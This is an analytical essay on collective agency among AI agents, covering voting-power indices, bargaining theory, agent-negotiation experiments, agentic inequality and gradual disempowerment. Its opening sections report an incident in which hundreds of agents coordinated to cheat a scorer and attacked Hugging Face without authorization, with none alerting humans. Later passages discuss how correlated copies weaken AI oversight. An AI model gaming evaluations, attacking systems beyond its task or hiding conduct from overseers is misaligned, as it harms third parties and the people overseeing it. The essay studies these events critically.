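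The agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could declare itself the owner of a resource, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO or STOP to block an action. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate recalled how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

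The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent. Another posted a HOLD on some shared code, found that someone had changed it anyway, and decided to change it back. After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

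### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could give the group useful information but were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The successor assigned recruiters to find volunteers, especially among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. In one early experiment, an agent tried something that might end its run, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat the test.

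An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to honor its commitment, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing and that the results would "save hundreds." KAM1196A seems to have decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance of passing, but agreed under pressure after concluding that this chance might already be close to zero.

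Agents that reason this way need to care only a little about others to sacrifice their own chances. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. It should make the sacrifice even if it cares only a hundredth as much about another agent's success as about its own, because 3 × 0.01 is more than 0.02. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to care at least a sixth as much. The sacrifices of agents that thought they had already failed are therefore weak evidence that they valued the group's success as much as their own.

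At least one agent put its own task ahead of helping the others. It had invented a way for agents to send each other information about the scorer after submitting their answers, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk of failing was too high. Still, the investigators did not notice agents using others' work without contributing. Training may help explain this. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator played an important part in making them defer to one another.

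### How the attack spread

On July 11, an agent made a first breakthrough against Hugging Face, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had already spent four hours or more using the board. Over 90% of them took part, though some may have participated only briefly.

The analysts looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications carefully.

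| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Learning about or reaching the scorer** | 97 |
| **Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Gaining shared tools or access** | 66 |
| **Following an assignment or division of labor** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents or the group** | 21 |

If these figures are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve an aim they already had. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One agent refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a real person for access to data, and accepted a veto from an agent that objected on ethical grounds. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

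Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the analysts had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Was the group one agent?

The group comes closest to counting as one agent under the interpretive criterion. Treating it as an agent that wanted a general way to pass the test, and thought the scorer checked how agents got their codes, explains most of the large projects and the sudden move to Hugging Face when that looked more promising. A single agent controlling 1,200 bodies would also have been willing to lose a few of them to learn how the scorer worked. But it would not have had to recruit them, argue with them or remind them of their promises. The successor also complained of "too many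 duplicate efforts."

The description was also written after the events, so it has not passed the kind of test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose. A fairer test would give one forecaster only the group's apparent goal and beliefs on July 10, give another the individual agents' goals, and compare how well each predicted the next day's events.

List and Pettit's account requires more organization. The countdown over the missing file resembles Pettit's plan for making plans, because the agents had a way to deal with an unforeseen situation. The group also depended little on any one member. Its work continued after PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and agents that found the board after July 13 adopted the practice of signing messages. However, the group had no common procedure for deciding what it believed or wanted. Any agent could propose a project, and others joined if they found it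 worthwhile.

KAM1196A's promise is the best evidence of joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because another agent treated it as something KAM1196A could not simply withdraw. Most agents seem to have made no such promise to the group. They picked a part of the work that looked useful and started on it.

It is also unclear how much weight to give the agents' words. In *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao suggests that terms such as "collective" and "sacrifice" may be convenient ways to allocate work and need not imply anything like human solidarity. An experimenter could reword the messages and see whether the agents acted differently. One case Rao takes from OpenAI's report suggests that some words did matter. An agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized, but went ahead after another agent posted GO, which it treated as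 permission.

### Grinbaum's middle position

The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum calls the group "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board its members used. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) argues that it amounts to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation." Nobody created the Board deliberately, it outlasted individual members, it contained different roles, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that the agents' interactions produced an order that then constrained them from outside. For example, when KAM1196A wanted to delay, it faced expectations that agents like itself had created.

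Grinbaum denies that the Board was like a corporation, because its membership kept changing and it had no unified way of making decisions and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. Different agents led it at different times. He also finds no moment when the agents agreed to become a group, and thinks people will be tempted to invent one, like the oath that the fallen angels swear on Mount Hermon in the ancient Book of the Watchers.

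Many accounts of the incident treat the group as a single entity. Axios wrote "They built an organization" in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a civilization and argued that their behavior makes no sense without concepts like motivation and collaboration. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026) preferred "tribe" to "swarm" because the agents had norms, made sacrifices and built institutions. These labels fit some of the evidence, but they can obscure how loosely the agents were connected.

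Grinbaum's middle position seems right, though his idea of self-transcendence establishes little by itself. He compares the Board's autonomy to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them, but shoppers queuing in a crowded mall would pass that test. The Board's members divided up work, handed over unfinished projects and held one another to promises, which is stronger evidence that the Board was more than a crowd.

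### How much similarity explains

These agents may have acted alike without forming a collective agent, because they ran nearly the same model and had similar tasks. A speaker quoted in the forum post *The Hugging Face cascade* says of such agents that "it's like one guy, really." Selection may have made them even more alike, since Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. We can therefore infer little from the 90% who joined the attack about what the tens of thousands of others would have done.

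Some details support this explanation. Two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes. Agents also often understood messages that seemed far too brief to understand, which the investigators think may be because they shared a model and had similar tasks. But another agent explicitly copied the idea after seeing a mailbox, so agents also influenced each other directly.

*The Hugging Face cascade* argues that the agents cannot have been so alike, because the attack spread too slowly. In its model, an agent joins once it sees that enough others have joined. If all agents had the same threshold, participation would have risen from 20% to 90% in about 20 minutes, but it took about ten hours. This is weak evidence against similarity, because the estimate assumes that agents update every seven minutes, and the post acknowledges that there is no sign they could see how many others had joined.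 Identical agents could also have joined at different times because they were busy with other work or had not yet read the news.

Another forum post, *Liquid intelligence*, suggests that the agents had only a weak sense of being separate from one another, so they absorbed each other's messages into their own work. On this view, the group was "one fragmentary agent powered by many AI models." That might explain why so many joined without much deliberation. It fits less well with the behavior of KAM1196A, which was reluctant, and of the agent that protected its own task, since both clearly distinguished their own prospects from everyone else's.

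The agents' similarity can explain most of why they wanted the same thing and understood each other so easily, but not how they came to do different parts of the same project. The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. They also say that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied, and that they can't tell how much of the coordination helped.

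Laboratory studies of imitation can separate the effects of agents' similarity from their influence on each other by controlling what each agent sees, but nobody controlled this in July. A researcher could run the same model on impossible tasks in a sealed simulation, with some agents isolated and others in groups, and give each group a different opening project. If all the groups ended up with the same plan as the isolated agents, similarity would be the better explanation. If each group kept building on its opening project even after its first members had gone, the group would have something closer to a goal of its own.

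## Unequal power inside and between groups

On OpenAI's message board, an agent with a large computing budget could assign work to other agents, which were free to refuse it. In groups with formal rules, influence is easier to measure, and it can be surprisingly unequal. Suppose nine partners run a firm by majority vote, and five of them privately agree to vote as a bloc for whatever most of the five want. Three partners can then decide what the firm does even if the other six object, so the firm acts as a single agent but serves only a third of its members.

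### Votes and power

The number of votes a member has can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so the shareholder with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others.

In 1946, the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a way to measure this, which Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain in *A Priori Voting Power*. If every member votes yes or no by tossing a coin, a member's power is the probability of being decisive, meaning that switching their vote would change the result. Here, each shareholder is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The Banzhaf index, named after a lawyer who rediscovered the idea in 1965, is each member's probability divided by the total for all members. Each of the three shareholders has an index of 1/3.

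| Votes | Needed to pass | Chance of being decisive | Banzhaf index | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **49, 49, 2** | 51 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% |
| **49, 49, 2** | 52 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 25% |
| **49, 49, 2** | 99 | 25%, 25%, 25% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 12.5% |
| **51, 47, 2** | 51 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1, 0, 0 | 50% |

If a proposal needs 52 votes instead of 51, the smallest shareholder loses all power, because 49 and 2 votes are no longer enough. If the threshold stays at 51 but two votes move from the second shareholder to the first, the second has no power despite still holding 47% of the votes. When a proposal needs 99 votes, the index is the same as in the first row, but each member is decisive only half as often. The index therefore can't show whether a member has more power under one rule than under another.

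Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg's vote could not change the result of some decisions of the European Economic Community. In the Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Proposals from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries' yes votes totaled 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

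*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the country was less powerless than this suggests. Some decisions that did not begin with a Commission proposal also needed the approval of four countries, so Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome when only the three largest countries were in favor. Luxembourg also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had voted as a bloc, with its position set by majority, Luxembourg's chance of being decisive on Commission proposals, which is Penrose's measure of power, would have risen from 0 to 19%. Belgium and the Netherlands would have stayed at 19%, the large countries would have risen from 31% to 38%, and the Council would have passed 31% of proposals instead of 22%.

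These figures describe only the power that comes from the voting rule itself. As Felsenthal and Machover point out, actual influence also depends on diplomacy and on what the members want. If two of three equal shareholders nearly always agree, the third has the same formal power but rarely changes the outcome. Someone can also get their way without extra power. The five shareholders who chose between a clean and a dirty technology had equal votes, yet the firm always did what the shareholder whose preference was in the middle wanted.

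Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 index instead estimates power as the share of a prize each member could expect if the winning side divided it up. If three members have 50, 25 and 25 votes and 51 are needed to win, the largest member has 60% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 67% on the Shapley-Shubik index. James Coleman objected that groups usually vote on whether to do something, and the winners can't then divide the consequences as they like. His objection seems right for a vote on pollution, but less so for parties dividing up government posts.

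### Where a group's weights come from

Many groups have no voting rule, and those that do had to agree on it first. Bargaining theory offers an explanation of how groups might reach agreement, and of where the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves undetermined could come from.

The mathematician John Nash started from what two parties can achieve together and what each would get without a deal. If a deal gives them *x* and *y*, and they would get *a* and *b* without one, his solution is the deal that maximizes

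(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*)

Suppose two parties can split 100 and care only about how much they get. Let *x* be the first party's share. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 50. If the first party can get 40 without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 70.

| First gets alone | Second gets alone | First's share of 100 | Second's share of 100 |
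|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The same reasoning can produce a group's weights. Ann and Bob's café could become a late-night bar, worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Bob, add a lunch menu, worth 7 and 6, or become a bakery, worth 2 and 10. If both would get 0 without a deal, the products of their gains are 20 for the bar, 42 for the lunch menu and 20 for the bakery, so they add the lunch menu. If Ann could get 6 by leaving and Bob would still get 0, the bar scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the lunch menu 1 × 6 = 6. Ann would refuse the bakery, so if they have to choose one plan outright, the café becomes a bar. An observer who knew only how much Ann and Bob liked each plan would conclude that Ann's weight had risen above 4/7, since the weighted sum favors the bar only above that point.

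Nash's solution has no built-in bias toward either party. According to *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the only solution with four attractive properties. It is Pareto optimal, it gives equal shares to parties in identical positions, it does not depend on the units used to measure utility, and it gives no subset of the parties a reason to bargain again over their shares. Yet it gives 70 to the party that started with 40. Both parties gain 30 from the deal, so the gap between them remains 40.

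A party that fears losing can also get a worse deal. Suppose neither party gets anything without a deal, but the second party's utility is the square root of its money, so the first few pounds matter most to it. The product of the two utilities is then largest when the second party gets only 33 of the 100 pounds. If poorer people are less able to risk the talks breaking down, they will tend to get worse deals even when both sides have the same alternatives.

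Other solutions may also favor the side with more power. In 1954, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analyzed a dispute between two men, Luke and Matthew, over a limited resource. Open conflict was the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew could press for more by threatening it. *Game Theory and Ethics* compares three well-known solutions to this problem, all of which leave Matthew better off than Luke.

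One defense of the 70–30 split is that the first party would have had its 40 anyway, but that defense depends on how the first party got the 40. The table also shows why bargaining can reward harm. If the second party could get 20 alone, the first would receive only 60, so the first would gain 10 by destroying the second's alternative. A procedure that treats both parties alike afterward would not undo that harm.

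### Does domination make a group more of an agent?

A group with one dominant member is often easier to predict. If Dana decides alone for the firm with three partners, its preferences no longer form a cycle, so nobody can charge it fees for returning to where it started. A group with a dominant member can also act more often than one that needs everyone's consent. If shareholders vote yes or no at random, a majority shareholder passes half of all proposals, while three shareholders who must be unanimous pass an eighth. Coleman called the probability that a proposal passes "the power of the collectivity to act." Three equal shareholders who decide by majority also pass half, but they can end up with inconsistent preferences. Thomas Hobbes argued more broadly for concentrated power, saying that people need a sovereign to escape war with one another.

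The opposing argument is that Dana's firm has become an instrument. Knowing Dana is enough to predict what the firm will do, as with a firm that does whatever its founder wants. If Dana hands control to Eli, the firm will pursue the laboratory Eli wants instead of the warehouse Dana wanted. The employees let Dana do far more than one person could do alone, as a crane lets its driver lift more, but they don't give the firm a goal of its own.

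Both arguments seem right, because concentrated power can make a group more unified without making it more independent of its members. An observer could distinguish unity from independence by seeing what happens when the leader changes. A new director may personally prefer other aims but keep pursuing the old ones because the organization's charter, staff and budget all push that way. Such an organization has more agency of its own than one whose aims change with its director.

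Concentrated authority also does not always mean domination. The safety leads who helped teams of coding agents could change any file, but they used this authority for a goal the whole team already had. A group can also serve its members badly when no member dominates. For example, the ten partners who shared their output equally all worked too little.

Whether a goal belongs to a company or to its owner may not matter much to outsiders. A tenant facing eviction by the company needs to know what it will do next, and a single goal may predict that in either case. The difference matters more to someone who wants to change the company's behavior, because they need to know whether to persuade one person or reform an organization.

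### When stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones

People who let AI agents bargain for them may get unequal results because some agents bargain better than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded for them without consulting them again. The employees carried out the deals from one market, in which every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

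In two of the three versions Anthropic ran for comparison, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

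The participants barely seemed to notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people in the survey who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split could be due to chance, or to a real preference that the survey was too small to confirm. People might find it hard to notice a loss of two or three dollars on a deal when they can't see what another agent would have achieved.

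The instructions employees gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less, and they did not sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The experiment had no group that traded without agents, so it can't show whether people with Haiku did worse than they would have on their own.

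An earlier simulation found similar gaps between older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. When a strong buyer faced a weak seller, the price was on average 9.5% lower than when both agents were strong. When a weak buyer faced a strong seller, the price was 1% to 2% higher. If a shop pays 80 for something it would normally sell for 100, a 9.5% price cut takes away almost half its profit.

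Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. The smallest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price. A rich user with a careless agent may therefore get a worse deal than a poorer user.

### What decides who gains

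Stronger agents may get better deals because of their opening offers rather than a better understanding of the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents who knew the other side's preferences modeled them accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A sale in Anthropic's market fits this finding. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

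The ability to refuse also matters. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes games in which one agent asks another for something it holds. Even after excluding the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation in how much the holder gave up, while the requester's identity explained only 4%. Training a small model on the behavior of two holders that never lost cut its losses from 95% to 1%, which suggests that a small model can learn to protect its user. However, an agent that learns mainly to refuse could also turn down trades that would benefit both sides.

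Users who can spare the time to take part may have another advantage. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), where other AI models played the users, agents got higher payouts when their user was present. They also misbehaved more often, so part of the advantage may have come at the other side's expense in ways a user would not approve of.

Whoever designs a market may have more influence over the outcome than someone who buys a better agent. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested the same agents in several kinds of market. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains from trade when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them, because the side that posted prices often made more generous offers than it needed to. When agents bargained in pairs, they split the gains roughly equally but achieved only 56.4% of the possible total, compared with 88.6% in a market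 that matched all bids and offers together.

### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality*, by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and outcomes that can arise when some people have AI agents and others don't, or when some have more agents or better ones. Sharp and colleagues argue that this inequality differs from earlier gaps in access to computers or the internet because people can delegate whole tasks to many agents at once, and one person's agents may compete directly with another's.

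Some people lack access to agents because they can't afford one, don't have support in their language, or don't know how to give an agent a complex task. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by giving every participant an agent and interviewing them about what they wanted.

An agent's quality can matter even when there is no opposing agent. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a Christmas shopping simulation in which nine models made 6,156 trips. Only Claude Opus never bought the obviously fake offer. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa also found clear differences between consumer shopping agents, and that nearly half of all attempts failed.

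A person with more agents can find better alternatives to a deal. Suppose each agent finds an outside offer that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, and its user keeps the best one. The best offer averages 20 with one agent, 36 with nine and 39.6 with ninety-nine. If the user then splits 100 with someone who has no alternative, Nash's bargaining solution gives the user an average of 60, 68 or 69.8. The first eight extra agents therefore add 8 to the user's average share, while the next ninety add only 1.8. Sharp and colleagues also note that returns may fall sharply when the agents are very similar.

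Cheap agents could narrow some gaps, because the rich may gain little from having hundreds of agents if everyone can afford several good ones. Sharp and colleagues add that agents could fill in benefit forms, compare prices, flag deceptive offers and let small firms do work that once required a large staff. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could also greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

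There is still little direct evidence for this. *Diagon* (2026) found that wealth in a simulated economy was less unequal when AI agents could pay one another to do tasks than when each did its own. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has nearly everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without it. But 14% of the adequate work was underpaid, and the experiment measured the wealth of agents, not of people. Studies of workers have found that AI tools can help less experienced staff most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this will carry over to agents that manage entire processes with little human input.

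Gaps may also widen because companies can sell better agents at higher prices, and large firms can improve theirs with data that nobody else has. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone use the model, but those with more computing power and engineers can do more with it. People with few other sources of help may also depend most on their agents, and so suffer most when an agent works badly or a service fails. The bargaining experiments show that differences in agent quality can cost people money, but not that poor people will have the worse agents, which depends on prices and policy.

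Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. This could be a public agent or a private one subsidized by a government. Another proposal is to certify agents' abilities so that users can choose to deal only with agents of similar skill. This might protect weaker agents, but it could shut their users out of the best markets. Developers could instead limit how hard their agents press an advantage. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they represent a client without crushing the other side.

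Agents could also make it easier for people in weak positions to bargain together. A hundred tenants whose agents bargain as a bloc could threaten to leave a hundred flats empty, which would cost a landlord far more than losing one tenant. The bloc would still need a way to weigh its members' interests. If it adopted whatever a small committee wanted, it could act without most of the tenants, as the firm did with the six partners.

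## What follows for a world with many AI agents

The agents of a hundred tenants could form one bloc, split into rival blocs or never agree on anything. Researchers predict a similar range of outcomes for AI agents in general. Some expect them to combine into a few powerful group agents. Others expect them to stay separate and often fail to coordinate, and still others think human institutions will continue to set the rules.

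An older prediction has elements of all of these. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would probably arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as a single machine with its own long-term goals. Companies now sell AI as a service, but many of these services use general-purpose models, which often work as agents. It is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2019 that the services won't together form a system with goals.

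### Automated firms

A company with no human employees could be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, with goals and beliefs that differ from those of the AI agents inside it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe such companies as one way for AI to go from the level of a typical person to superintelligence, which they define as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. No single agent in the company would have to be that capable, just as no single scientist knows everything that the staff of a research institute know together.

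This expectation depends on agents gaining more by combining than they lose to coordination, and the evidence for that from experiments on teams is mixed. Human organizations gain a lot from specialization, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialization among today's AI agents is often superficial, and that the gains often come from doing many things at once.

For AI agents to form a larger agent, something also has to give them a common goal. They might instead trade in a market, with prices coordinating them much as prices coordinate people. Such a market could solve very hard problems without being an agent, since its behavior may not be predictable from any single goal. For only a few groups to become powerful, large groups would also have to keep outcompeting small ones, and governments would have to allow it.

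### Separate agents

Most agents may instead act for different people and have goals that only partly overlap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this could go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may end up in conflict, which here means any outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. Agents may also collude where people want them to compete, like the sellers that kept their prices high.

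In one experiment, two AI drivers had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. When both drivers were copies of an ordinary model, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The drivers also couldn't talk to each other, and might have agreed on a side if they could.

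Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict may not become rarer, because a more capable agent can be better at taking advantage of others. Even perfectly loyal agents will clash when their users' interests do. But the pessimistic view that conflict will persist assumes that agents and their users won't find good ways to settle disagreements, and AI might help them do so. Hammond and colleagues mention that AI systems could mediate disputes, search for compromises and check that the parties keep their agreements.

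### Human institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. The paper develops the position of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species.

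Their expectation holds only while important work has to pass through people who can delay or refuse it, and a lot of work doesn't. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing, and the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. Neither required a regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks like these, whose results are easy to check, and open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by leading agents. But if that gap closes, AI will no longer need human help with the work, so institutions will have to rely on their authority to say no.

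Each of these expectations could be right in a different setting. For example, a company's agents might work as a unit, fail to reach a sensible deal with a supplier's agents, and still need a human inspector's permission to open a factory.

### What unites AI agents and what keeps them apart

A firm can duplicate an AI agent by copying its model and everything it remembers, which it can't do with its best human manager. Developers can also let copies share what they learn by averaging the weight changes from each copy's training and applying the result to all of them, which is far quicker than having one employee teach another.

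Fast communication removes another obstacle, the loss of information as instructions pass through layers of management. If each manager can direct ten people, instructions pass through four steps to reach 10,000 employees. If each step preserves 90% of what matters, only 66% arrives. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly.

These advantages are greatest when all the agents have the same *principal*, the person or organization an agent acts for. Suppose two copies of a model represent the buyer and the seller of a house. They may reason identically, but the buyer's agent shouldn't reveal the highest price the buyer would pay, and the seller's agent has no reason to believe what the buyer's agent says about that price. If the two copies acted as one, at least one of them would probably be failing its principal.

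Commitment is another problem. An agent may promise to deliver goods next month, but its principal can change its instructions or replace it before then. Agents have one possible advantage over people, because they might be able to show each other the programs they will use to decide. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of transparency as a direction for research on trust. Each agent would still need assurance that the program it inspected is the one that will run.

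### A hundred independent agents or a hundred copies

Copies of an agent are easier to unify, but they may also fail together. Suppose that each of 100 agents cooperates with probability 0.99. If they act independently, the probability that all of them cooperate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they are perfectly correlated copies, they all cooperate 99% of the time and all fail to cooperate the other 1%.

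In both groups, one agent fails on average. Which group is safer depends on how many failures the task can tolerate.

| What the task requires | Success with independent agents | Success with perfectly correlated copies |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 cooperate** | 37% | 99% |
| **At least 95 cooperate** | 99.95% | 99% |
| **At least one cooperates** | almost 100% | 99% |

If all 100 agents know a secret and one leak would be disastrous, copies are much safer than independent agents. Independent agents are safer for reviewing a design, when only one of them needs to report a problem.

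The size of the damage matters too. Suppose it grows with the square of the number of agents that fail, because a few failures are easy to repair but a hundred at once would overwhelm the people repairing them. The average damage is then 1.99 with independent agents and 100 with copies, since the copies all fail together one time in a hundred and do damage of 10,000 when they do. A government might therefore accept frequent small failures among the agents that run a country's power grid in return for making a general blackout less likely.

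Correlated failures are especially dangerous when one agent has to check another. If a worker misbehaves 1% of the time and an independent overseer misses 1% of cases, misbehavior goes undetected 0.01% of the time. If the overseer is a copy of the worker that fails exactly when the worker does, misbehavior goes undetected 1% of the time. Even an independent overseer that missed 10% of cases would be better than the copy, because misbehavior would go undetected only 0.1% of the time.

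Real agents fall somewhere in between. If the 100 agents behaved alike in half of the cases and independently in the other half, they would all cooperate 68% of the time and all fail 0.5% of the time. Using models from different companies may reduce the correlation, though not to zero if the companies trained them on similar data. Agents can also pick up each other's faults after training, as happened when cheating spread between them.

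Copies do have an advantage in testing, because a developer who finds that one copy fails in a certain situation knows the others would too and can correct them all at once. But an attacker who finds the weakness first can also use it against every copy.

### Gradual disempowerment

Human institutions may set the rules for AI agents and still not serve people well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures could stop serving people even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

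People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they depend on people. Someone can buy coffee because other people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer earns a living too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does most of the work, most of that money will go elsewhere, and companies will have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

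States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to consider people's interests. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Its security forces might also consist of machines that never refuse an order. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because ideas that ruined the community that held them tended to die out with it. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on could survive without healthy human communities.

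These institutions may not correct one another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, from a severe one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

This could happen even if no group agent wants it. Companies and ministries could be in a social dilemma, where each hands over decisions to AI because its rivals are doing so. The process may also begin before AI agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with mixed teams of people and AI assistants, which could win by being more efficient even if their work reflects human values less well.

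The main reply is that people would still own capital. In the forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that income from capital would go to its human owners, whose AI systems could invest it for them. Since few people own much capital, he expects power to become concentrated among a small elite rather than lost by everyone. He thinks presidents and chief executives would lose power too only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it didn't do what people want. Otherwise, he argues, their AI advisers would warn them, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a response.

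This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would be disempowered, though people without capital still could be. It also assumes that those nominally in charge of an institution will control its AI systems. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. An AI system could likewise be loyal to a ministry or a company as a group agent without being loyal to the person who heads it.

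*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how long AI's need for people would protect them. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, and suppose this share is enough to keep them working. An AI that cares nothing for people will let them have it only if it can produce more from the remaining 80% with their help than from 100% without it. Trade can therefore protect people only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without their help. If it needs no help, people keep their share only if they can make it lose more than a fifth of its output or if it cares about them.

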